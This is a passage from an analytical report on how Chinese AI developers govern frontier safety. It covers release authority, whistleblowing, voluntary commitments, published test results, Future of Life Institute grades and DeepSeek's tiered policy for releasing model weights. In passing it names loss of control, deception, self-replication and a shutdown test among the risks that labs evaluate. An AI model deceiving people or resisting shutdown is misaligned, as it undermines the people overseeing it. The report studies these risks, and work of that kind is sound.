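The index does not cover Ant Group, Tencent, Baidu or ByteDance, but there is other evidence that the first three employ specialists. AI Safety in China reported that Ant's researchers worked with Tsinghua University on a five-layer security framework for OpenClaw, an AI agent whose spread made agent safety a national concern in China. Tencent's Zhuque Lab, part of its security organisation, publishes a free tool for finding weaknesses in AI systems. Baidu and Ant staff contributed to a report on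 frontier risk for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international body. But a company can publish good security research and still release a model over the researchers' objections. To know whether it would, an outsider needs to know whom the researchers report to and how the company approves releases, and papers and tools do not provide that information.

### Who can stop a release?

It is not very clear who has the final say on safety decisions at Western labs either. At OpenAI, a board committee can reverse a decision, but the company's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the index's reviewers want that power removed. Google DeepMind has not made clear which internal body could halt a deployment against its executives' wishes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of safety policy share their decisions on risk reports with the board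 and an independent trust, but it is uncertain whether the board or the trust could veto those decisions.

The Western companies are ahead mainly because outsiders can read this much about them. A critic can point to the clause that lets OpenAI's leaders overrule their advisers and ask the company to delete it. When the reviewers assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in the summer of 2026, none of the three had published a comparable document, so the reviewers could only ask each company for one, in identical words. They can now criticise DeepSeek's December policy.

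Staff numbers are harder to compare than kinds of work, because Z.ai gave a figure while OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same question by listing teams, without headcounts. OpenAI's list includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), dangerous-capability evaluations, and oversight and control. Anthropic's includes alignment science and a team that attacks the company's own models. Z.ai's Center, by its own description, does none of this. ByteDance's new department is supposed to do some of it, including building tools to explain how models behave.

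### What people in the labs say

The best first-hand account of attitudes comes from the July 2026 World AI Conference, where Graylin and colleagues talked to lab staff and people close to the regulators. Graylin concluded from these conversations that labs treat safety as compliance and give loss of control little priority. Developers described the existing rules as already burdensome. He also noticed that they define artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stated goal of many labs, as something "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term aim among several. People who think of AGI this way will probably worry less about it escaping than people who imagine a new kind of mind.

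His account is based on conversations over a few days with people he does not name, and nobody counted the answers. Someone from a Chinese lab may also say different things to an American visitor than to a colleague. Still, it is a fair picture of July, consistent with the report that most labs kept safety inside compliance and with how little the companies had published by then.

Some people in the industry have spoken differently in public. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in Wuzhen that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, and that AI companies would have to defend the public. He was talking mostly about jobs. Two months earlier Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had named artificial superintelligence as his company's ultimate goal, so not everyone shares the modest definition that Graylin heard.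 Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it has an internal plan for keeping AGI controllable. It said it has not published the plan because the field is changing fast and the solutions are still uncertain.

The World Internet Conference report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) goes furthest on substance. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the work, and contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment. It also recommends setting thresholds in advance and giving people ways to take over or shut the system down. It lists loss of control, deception and self-replication among catastrophic risks, but ranks crime, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing. The report shows that people in these companies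 know the arguments and are willing to be named as contributors, but it does not represent any institution's position or establish whether their employers agree.

ByteDance's recruitment post is better evidence of a company's view because it commits money. In it, Seed wrote that safety and alignment are core capabilities that will determine whether models can be deployed at scale. This commercial argument will probably last longer inside a company than an appeal to conscience. Customers will not give an agent access to their accounts if it is liable to do things nobody asked for. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, since customers do not normally refuse to buy a model because it might help a terrorist somewhere else.

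### What the incentives reward

Fear of the regulator is the strongest pressure, and it favours content security. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), an essay from an American think tank, Channing Lee argues that Chinese developers worry first about breaking the rules on politically sensitive content, because a violation can endanger their future business. A catastrophe that may never happen tends to get less attention. Her essay is based on reading and judgement, not a survey of companies, but the launch tests and enforcement record are consistent with her argument.

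Price competition makes it harder to pay for anything that does not bring in customers. In May 2024 Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%, and Baidu made two of its own free the same day. Text models still earn little in China. The field has also narrowed quickly. The Shanghai conference showed more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer a year later. A lab that fears it will disappear next will tend to put its engineers on the next release. This is an inference from the economics, and there is no documented case of a Chinese lab cutting safety staff to pay for a price cut.

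Scarce computing power probably also limits safety work, because safety tests run on the same chips as training and customer requests. Engineers are scarce too, since some have to spend their time adapting models to Chinese-made chips. Several people at the labs told Graylin that companies short of resources are more likely to cut corners, but they also want Washington to sell them more chips, so their word alone is not enough evidence. ByteDance's promise to its new team is a counterexample, although ByteDance is much richer than the start-ups.

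Foreign customers are the most promising commercial influence for getting Chinese labs to do more work on frontier risk. The labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and customers there can ask for test results before they sign a contract. There is better evidence that foreign opinion affects company decisions in general than that it affects testing. For example, Graylin and colleagues report that start-ups planning to expand overseas often resist selling shares to the state because they expect foreign buyers to object.

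State shareholders' priorities depend on which part of the state they belong to. Central and local governments are both looking for stakes in AI start-ups. Local leaders' performance reviews cover jobs, growth in business and the tax base, innovation and social stability. The first three encourage a company to move fast, and the fourth encourages it to keep its chatbot out of political trouble. National policy also favours speed. The government wants AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a list of six kinds of AI risk that began with political security, including faked videos of senior leaders. A state investor could still ask about biological risks, and one that takes Framework 3.0 seriously might well do so, but there is no public example yet.

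Stock-market listings have mixed effects, because investors press for growth while exchanges and securities regulators require companies to disclose documents. Alibaba is the only one of the three Chinese companies in the index with a published code that tells employees how to report wrongdoing. It filed that code with the American securities regulator in 2014, the year it listed in New York. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, but five months later the index's researchers still found no public whistleblower policy at the company. Shanghai's STAR Market lets companies list before they make a profit, so start-ups can at least raise money there without promising quick returns.

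### Can employees object?

Staff are often the first to know that a test went badly or that a manager ignored the result. The Future of Life Institute scored companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, including anonymous reporting channels and protection for people who report a breach of a safety policy. A panel of seven experts separately graded each company's governance.

| Company | Whistleblowing policy (0–10) | Provisions specific to AI safety (0–10) | Governance grade |
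|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 10 | B |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | 9 | C- |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 6 | C |
| Meta | 4.7 | 8 | D+ |
| xAI | 1.0 | 0 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 0 | D- |
| Mistral | 0.5 | 0 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0 | F |

The zeros partly reflect a lack of disclosure, because the researchers gave no points where they had no information. Google and Meta earned much of their score from survey answers about policies that the public can't read in full, while Z.ai skipped those questions and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not return the survey. An internal policy at DeepSeek would therefore not show up in the table. Mistral and xAI also score close to zero, so the scores do not divide neatly between Chinese and Western companies.

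The difference in legal protection is clearer. California forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, and it requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports. China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers, including on AI safety, according to the index, so an engineer in Hangzhou takes a bigger risk by going to a journalist than one in San Francisco does.

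American staff have not always fared well either. Meta obtained an order barring a former director from promoting her memoir about the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature, although the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination. Outsiders know about these disputes because people talked about them, whereas the index found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation or leaks at DeepSeek or Z.ai. Their staff may be content, or they may be keeping quiet.

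Alibaba does have a public record of how it treated employees who spoke out, though the case did not involve AI. In August 2021 an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, after the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba dismissed the manager. In November it dismissed her too, for "spreading false information". It also dismissed ten colleagues who had publicised the case internally. In its code of ethics, Alibaba promises that nobody who reports a violation will suffer retaliation, and tells employees to take their concerns to the compliance officer.

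## What have Chinese developers promised, and how much do they publish?

Alibaba's code of ethics is a promise to its own staff. Chinese developers have also made public promises about the safety of their models, first at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and then in China that December. These promises are voluntary, so no regulator can fine a company for breaking them, but outsiders can check some of them because the companies promised to publish information.

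### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and France's Mistral. The UK government stressed in its announcement that the signatories included companies from China, but Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only one. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so the others had at least had the chance to discuss the commitments.

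Signatories' main duty is to set a risk limit in advance. They promised to assess risks at every stage of a model's life, decide which severe risks they would find unacceptable, and explain how they would keep their models below that limit. They also promised to keep investing in their ability to test models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the limit, the company must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in MLex, 2025).

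Suppose a company decides that none of its models may give an untrained person workable instructions for making a nerve agent. It then has to test each strong model for this. If a model fails, the company has to retrain it or add filters and test it again. If it still fails, the company can't release it.

Signatories were supposed to publish a safety framework setting out their limits and procedures. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the deadline as the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. Three days before that summit opened, the British government added more names to the list of signatories, including two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI. The list, in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has not changed since and does not include DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, Alibaba, Tencent,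 Baidu or ByteDance.

### The Chinese commitments

Many of the missing companies signed a Chinese document instead. In December 2024 the AIIA, the state-backed industry alliance, published its AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) with 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. According to Singer, 16 of the 17 had not made such commitments before. The other must be Zhipu, the only Chinese company on the Seoul list at the time.

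According to the summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the signatories promised to set up safety and risk management teams, test their models rigorously, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be more transparent and do safety research. The testing includes red-teaming, in which staff or hired specialists attack a model to find out what harm it could do. One line covers safety measures for open-source projects, which matter for companies that give their models away. The Seoul text has no close equivalent to this line.

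Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because the two are so similar and in places identical. He sees this as part of a pattern in which China tends to launch a domestic version of an international idea so that the idea has Chinese roots. For example, China published its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. If he is right, the Seoul text influenced many more Chinese companies than signed it.

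They did not copy the most demanding part, however. The Seoul commitments are built around red lines and what a company will do when a model reaches one. The Chinese commitments concentrate more on the security of data and infrastructure. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when the government wanted to show that its crackdown on technology companies was over. Whatever the reason, a company could keep every one of its Chinese promises, find in testing that a model was dangerous, say so, and release it anyway. (Other Chinese rules might still stop it.)

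Unlike the Seoul promises, the Chinese ones have the backing of a ministry, MIIT, through CAICT and the AIIA. Chinese companies have reason to treat such documents as early notice of regulation. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drafted a "self-discipline" pledge, and these became a foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

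### The July 2025 revision and DeepSeek's absence

CAICT, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions released an expanded version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. IT之家 (2025), a Chinese technology site, printed it in Chinese and English. The official English title, "China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework", uses both "security" and "safety" to translate the single Chinese word *anquan*. The new material covers international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. CAICT said it would work with the signatories to put the framework into practice through disclosures and testing.

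DeepSeek did not join this version. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) called the company "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments. A reader commented under the article that there had been no second round. According to the reader, the July document was the AIIA's plan for future work, and DeepSeek and other large companies had just reported on how they had carried out the first set of promises.

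CAICT's own announcement fits the reader's account fairly well, since it lists institutions as the framework's publishers and describes the companies' part as still to come. The reader's comment is unsigned, so it doesn't prove the account. Still, DeepSeek's absence is only weak evidence that the company objected to anything in the text, and no evidence that it withdrew from what it signed in December.

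Elmgren and colleagues describe the new emphasis on frontier risks as marginal. The addition is more interesting as a sign of what CAICT thought it could ask for, since a pledge with red lines had apparently been too much to ask seven months earlier.

### Which promises have they kept?

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. Z.ai had not published one by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest index. The deadline had passed almost 16 months earlier. Z.ai has an internal plan for AGI, but it doesn't meet the promise because it is unpublished. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies on the Seoul list, which also include MiniMax and 01.AI, had fulfilled their commitments.

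The most prominent Chinese framework comes from DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reported that DeepSeek published its risk policy in December 2026, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

Mistral, which signed in Seoul on the first day, also missed the deadline, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers asked it too to publish a full framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all published frameworks, but the institute found that all four had since weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own when a model approaches a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. This is a retreat from the hardest promise in the Seoul text, but critics could detect it by comparing the old and new frameworks.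 Z.ai has not published a framework that would allow such a comparison.

Alibaba's security team and Z.ai's Safety Center satisfy the literal wording of the promise about safety teams. That promise was easy to keep, because even a company that left safety to its compliance office could say it had people responsible for managing risk.

Red-teaming is nearly impossible to check from outside, because a company can do it in private and say nothing. The promise to be transparent about a model's capabilities and limitations is easier to check. If companies take it seriously, their releases should include test results, and a researcher can count how many do.

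### Thirty-one results for 857 releases

In 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for published safety results for 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31, or 3.6%, had a result that the researchers could match to the specific model, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine, or 1.1%, had one published by launch.

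Under a strict but sensible definition, a result had to be a specific finding about harmful answers, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities in a particular version of a model. A table showing how often that version answered harmful questions would count, but a general statement that the company had tested for safety would not.

Another 16 releases got their results after launch. The Russian security site SecurityLab (2026) gives the median delay as 42 days and the longest as 349. The timing of the remaining six is presumably unclear. A delay of six weeks matters most for open-weight models, because by then people have built them into products. DeepSeek, for example, published its results for R1 in a *Nature* paper eight months after it released the model's weights.

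SemiAnalysis found no published results for 813 releases, or 94.9%. For another 13, the companies had presumably published something about safety that the researchers could not tie to a particular model.

The nine documents that came out on time were also thin. Four dealt with how the model behaves, and three covered its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the dangers that most worry foreign governments. Those three were all that nine of China's leading developers published at launch on these dangers in more than five years. Z.ai came closest to a proper assessment of them with GLM-5.3. It specifically warned about the model's hacking skills in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

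SemiAnalysis's figures do not support SecurityLab's headline that China had thrown out its safety rules to beat Silicon Valley, as SecurityLab partly admits later in the article. SemiAnalysis counted publications, and companies may have run tests without publishing them. For many of these models they must have, because launch tests are compulsory for public chatbots in China. Very little of that work would show up in SemiAnalysis's figures unless the company also published it.

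The count also gives every release the same weight. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, and few of those can have been flagship models. If a company released a model in eight sizes and published a safety report on the largest, only one of the eight releases would count as documented under a strict match, although most people would say the company had done much of what it should. Someone worried about catastrophic misuse would care far more about the largest model than about a version small enough to run on a phone.

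SemiAnalysis's figure for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, somewhat weakens this objection. These models are newer and generally stronger than the rest, so if minor releases were the whole explanation, companies should publish results for them much more often. But 93% of them had no published results, which is hardly better than the rest. Some reasoning models are small too, so a count limited to each company's best model of the year would be more convincing.

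The totals pool all releases since 2021, so they can't show whether disclosure improved in 2026. The early releases date from before either set of promises, when few people anywhere expected developers to publish such tests. Disclosure may have improved since then, and GLM-5.3 is some evidence that it did.

These figures don't show that Chinese companies publish less than Western ones, because all 857 releases were Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually publish long safety reports with their flagship models, but they also release minor updates and small models, and Google, Meta and Mistral have released open weights in several sizes. The same strict method would lower their percentages too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably still come out well ahead, but confirming that would require counting their releases the same way.

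The count does show that a hospital or bank abroad considering a Chinese model on the day of its release will almost never find safety results from the developer. It has to run its own tests, wait for someone else's, or take the model on trust.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares Chinese and Western companies. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, whether it has a published safety framework and how its models do on safety benchmarks. They used public documents and a 35-question survey sent to each company. Five companies answered, including Z.ai but not xAI or Mistral.

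Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each area, though each expert did not necessarily grade every area. The panel included the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's score in each area is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its area scores, on a scale where A+ is 4.3 and F is 0.

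| Company | Overall score | Grade | Grade in Winter 2025 | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D- | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | C- | F | D- | D |
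| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | C- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D- | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not included | F | F | F | D- |

No company scored well, though the three leading American companies were clearly ahead of the rest. Among the others, nationality predicted little about the score. Z.ai and Alibaba scored above xAI, and all three Chinese companies scored above Mistral, the only European one. The institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one.

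Small differences in score are not reliable. Alibaba's D- and xAI's F are 0.22 points apart, and a slightly different panel or weighting of the indicators could easily reverse their order. Changes over time also need caution. DeepSeek fell from a D to an F in six months, but the institute added two indicators and a new panel member during that time, so DeepSeek may not have become more careless. The F also predates DeepSeek's new policy. Safety frameworks are one of the six areas graded, so the next edition should show how much the reviewers value a published document.

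Z.ai's and Alibaba's overall scores differed by a hundredth of a point, although Z.ai answered the survey and Alibaba did not. The reviewers praised Z.ai for being more transparent than its Chinese peers, but this seems to have raised its overall score very little, which is unfortunate if the institute wants more Chinese companies to reply. One reason may be that Z.ai revealed it was leaving the question of highly advanced AI to government guidance, which the reviewers criticised and one of them called "complete passivity".

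### Is it fair to grade companies on what they publish?

A Chinese developer could object that it reports to the authorities, so a foreign nonprofit reading websites will miss most of what it does. This objection is partly right. American companies built their safety reputations largely through public documents because, until recently, hardly any laws regulated their conduct. A Chinese company must report to the regulator and gains little at home from telling foreigners what is in those reports.

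The institute accepts much of this. In its limitations, it says it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Because of that last assumption, a company that exaggerates its tests in a long, flattering safety report will do better than one that tests carefully and publishes nothing.

Some of the indicators also suit Chinese companies poorly. Five of the ten information-sharing indicators record voluntary cooperation: reporting to a G7 process, signing the EU's code of practice, signing the Seoul commitments, answering the institute's own survey, and endorsing a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence for now. China is not in the G7, and the indicators don't include the AIIA commitments, which DeepSeek, Alibaba and many others signed.

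But the Future of Life Institute has tried to correct for the difference. It gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each area, so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies as if they operated under American rules. In the Winter 2025 edition, the institute reported that the Chinese rules gave firms there "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators, citing binding requirements to label AI-generated content and report incidents, and voluntary national standards for managing risk. Reviewers commended several practices that Chinese companies follow because the law requires them to.

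The summer reviewers were less generous, writing that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek mostly reflected China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership. So the panel seems to have taken Chinese regulation into account. If anything, regulation raised the grades, and the dispute is about whether a company deserves credit for obeying the law. Why a safeguard exists hardly matters to a foreign user as long as it also works outside China, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the company will do about a danger that no rule covers.

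The grades give the Chinese companies some support. Z.ai and Alibaba get their best grades on current harms, a C- each, ahead of Meta and xAI. That area relies heavily on benchmarks of model behaviour, so it depends less than the others on how much a company publishes. It also includes watermarking, where Chinese labelling rules help. Both companies get an F in risk assessment, where the reviewers look for evidence that a company tested for dangerous capabilities. An F there could mean that a company ran no such tests or that it kept them private, and the reviewers could not tell which.

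The regulator does not ask for the missing information either, since the launch tests set no pass mark for dangerous capabilities, and this weakens the companies' defence. If the CAC published every filing, readers would learn a lot about content security but little about most of what the institute calls risk assessment.

The filing also does little for users abroad. Someone running downloaded Qwen weights in Brazil can't see the CAC's file and has nobody to complain to. Companies that earn a growing share of their revenue abroad can't expect foreign customers to rely on a regulator that has no obligations to them.

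Alibaba and DeepSeek could easily have put their case by answering the survey, which covered outside testing, safety teams and internal use of models. They could have described what they do for the authorities without handing over confidential files. They may have had reasons to be careful about giving details to an American campaign group, but Z.ai responded and skipped the questions it preferred not to answer.

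The index is therefore a fair measure of what outsiders can know about a company, but a poor measure of how much testing the company does internally. Its single letter grade mixes the two, so a reader would need to check the separate areas before concluding from DeepSeek's F that the company does nothing.

CAICT already has some of the missing evidence. It regularly tests Chinese models, with the AIIA helping to recruit companies, and some of its tests have found serious risks. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models. But CAICT makes most of its results anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a foreign customer can learn that some Chinese model failed badly but not whether it is the one on its own servers. CAICT said in 2025 that it would use disclosure and testing to hold companies to their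 commitments. Publishing the names would be an easy way to do both, although companies that now volunteer their models might then stop.

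## How do Chinese developers decide whether a model can be released?

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, an early and detailed Chinese guide to deciding what to do with a model's test results. Any maker of general-purpose models could adopt it. The framework sets limits in four areas: cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

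Each area has red lines, which mark outcomes that the two organisations consider intolerable, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a model is getting close to one. To judge where a model stands, testers consider its abilities together with where people will use it and the source of the threat. A model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus is less of a problem inside a secure laboratory than on a public website.

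If a model has crossed neither a yellow line nor a red line, the developer can deploy it as usual and keep monitoring it. If it has crossed a yellow line, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control how people use the model. If it has crossed a red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

The yellow zone is awkward for companies that publish weights, because they can't control how people use a downloaded copy. Taken literally, the framework would keep the weights of many yellow-zone models private. But neither organisation can make a company follow it. DeepSeek has taken up part of the framework, since its new policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0, according to ChinaTechNews. DeepSeek wrote its own rules for decisions about open weights.

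### DeepSeek's policy, step by step

DeepSeek looked at frontier risks before it had published a policy on them. In 2025 Digitimes, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of these risks, but DeepSeek did not disclose its scope or date. In 2026 DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published the results on 25 November.

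The 12-page policy followed eight days later. DeepSeek calls it a summary, so its staff presumably work from a longer text. The fullest press account is 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

DeepSeek chose four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers nearly the same four. For each model, DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer it through its website and API and whether to publish the weights.

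Next, testers assess what the model can do in each risk area, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 explains that a model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to is a different case from one that deceives them unprompted.

This distinction is most useful for loss of control, where the concern is what a model will do on its own. A model's tendencies are less reassuring about misuse, because someone who downloads the weights can change them with a little fine-tuning.

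Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the filters it runs on its own servers. This is a sensible rule because the filters made a large difference in Concordia's shutdown test. In a more demanding test, the developer would first train the model to stop refusing requests, because attackers can do that too.

The results put the model in one of three tiers. DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with a reference group of frontier models, the best models that developers offer only through controlled channels.

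| Tier | The model's ability in a given risk area | Before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It must pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier group | DeepSeek must do a red-line analysis, apply its safeguards strictly, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
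| L3 | At or above the frontier group | A red-line analysis must show a safety margin, recorded internally, and the committee must approve |

A red-line analysis compares the risk that remains after all safeguards with a level the company considers unacceptable. DeepSeek's staff record how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, and how uncertain they are and why. They also record the model's "marginal contribution" to the risk, which is what it adds beyond the tools people already have, and its "cumulative contribution", which is presumably meant to account for a series of releases that each add a little.

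For L2 models, DeepSeek says it will prefer safeguards that still work after release. This favours changes to the model over filters around it. For example, a developer can leave dangerous virology papers out of the training data. Anyone who downloads the model then has to supply the missing knowledge, which is harder than removing a refusal. DeepSeek already screens its training data and trains the model on human-labelled examples, so the practical question is how thoroughly it does this for dangerous science.

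DeepSeek does not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can instead pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

The AI science and technology ethics committee oversees all of this. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can also invite outside experts when it needs them, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

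DeepSeek also promises to publish a model card, a short document describing the model, with every release of a general-purpose model. Besides the usual technical details, the card must confirm that the company assessed the model under the policy, list the risk areas covered, summarise the results (including any from outside testers) and give the reasons for release. Chinese developers have rarely published safety results at launch, so this could be the most useful promise in the policy for people abroad.

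After publishing the weights, DeepSeek will watch for public reports and research about the model and take complaints through a contact channel. It also says its licence and terms of use will cover the harms in all four areas. But the MIT License does not restrict what people use a model for, so the company would have to add separate terms, which criminals would ignore anyway.

### An ordinary model with one unusual ability

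A made-up case helps explain DeepSeek's design. Suppose the company trains a model that is mediocre at coding, mathematics and writing but very good at working out why a laboratory procedure failed, because its biology data was unusually good. On a general leaderboard, it ranks below several models that anyone can already download. Its scores in the four risk areas, on an invented scale from 0 to 100, might look like this.

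| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier group | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 40 | 55 | 80 | L1 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 78 | 50 | 75 | L3 |
| Harmful manipulation | 45 | 50 | 60 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 35 | 45 | 65 | L1 |

DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The model's L3 in biology is therefore enough to prevent release of the weights under the ordinary procedure, even though its general ranking is modest.

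Suppose DeepSeek's red line is that no model may enable someone without laboratory training to produce a dangerous pathogen. Testers give the model, without filters, to volunteers who have no such training and ask them to plan a harmless procedure of similar difficulty. If the volunteers can plan most of it, there is no safety margin and DeepSeek can't publish the weights.

DeepSeek could still offer the model on its own servers, where it can block questions about pathogens and close suspicious accounts. That is a separate decision. It could also retrain the model without the most dangerous material. If the new version scores 45 in biology, it is L1 in all four areas, and DeepSeek can publish it after the ordinary safety assessment.

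Setting tiers by area is probably the best feature of DeepSeek's design, because specialised training can make a model dangerous in one field long before it is strong overall. A company that judged models only by average ability would have published the first version.

### What happens when rivals move?

The same example shows the main weakness, which is that a model's level can drop because another company publishes a stronger one. Say DeepSeek shelves the first version, and six months later another company publishes an open-weight model that scores 82 in biology. The shelved model has not changed, but it is now weaker than the strongest open-weight model, so it drops from L3 to L1. DeepSeek would no longer need a red-line analysis or the committee's approval to publish it, even though the earlier analysis found no safety margin.

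So the least careful developer in the world can lower DeepSeek's requirements without anyone at DeepSeek deciding to lower them. The ordinary safety assessment still applies, and a responsible committee would remember what the model did in the earlier tests, but the written rules would not require the committee to act on those results. DeepSeek could fix this by doing a red-line analysis for every flagship model, whatever its tier.

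A reasonable defence of relative tiers is that if anyone can already download a model that gives good advice on writing malware, releasing a slightly weaker one adds little danger. Withholding it would prevent few attacks and deny researchers, small companies and network defenders a useful tool. DeepSeek makes a version of this argument when it says open weights let defenders run models on their own machines.

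Comparisons are also easier to make than absolute judgements. Nobody knows at what test score a model becomes dangerous, but a tester can tell fairly quickly whether one model is better than another. A fixed limit set in 2024 would probably look arbitrary by now. Some American developers' promises to pause also depend on comparisons.

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, reports an interview with an engineer at Zhipu who said that publishing the weights of China's most advanced models changes little. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to run the models on a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the one country that has it, the United States, already has stronger models.

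That is partly right about very large models. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, puts the minimum for running Z.ai's model at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can handle. But people can rent suitable machines, and a single attack on a hospital does not require thousands of copies of the model. The engineer was also talking about threats to China, but the harm could happen anywhere.

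The hardware point also applies to DeepSeek's tiers, which compare what models can do but not how cheaply people can run them. A small model that matches the best open-weight model in hacking but runs on a gaming computer gives many more people the same ability. Staff could record this under the marginal contribution, but only if they think to look for it.

The defence is weakest for L3. People can use frontier models only through a company that can filter their questions and block their access. Publishing a model of equal ability removes that control, so the added danger may be large even though the ability is not new. DeepSeek seems to accept this, since it compares models with the frontier group separately and sets a condition there that is much harder to meet.

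It is unclear how often L3 will matter in practice. The best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones in general ability, so most of DeepSeek's flagships would probably fall in L2. That could change if American companies keep their strongest models from the public. ChinaTechNews describes DeepSeek's frontier group as including only models that DeepSeek can reach through a commercial interface. If that is right, withheld models would not count, so the frontier line would be lower and a Chinese model would reach it sooner.

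### Judgement without published numbers

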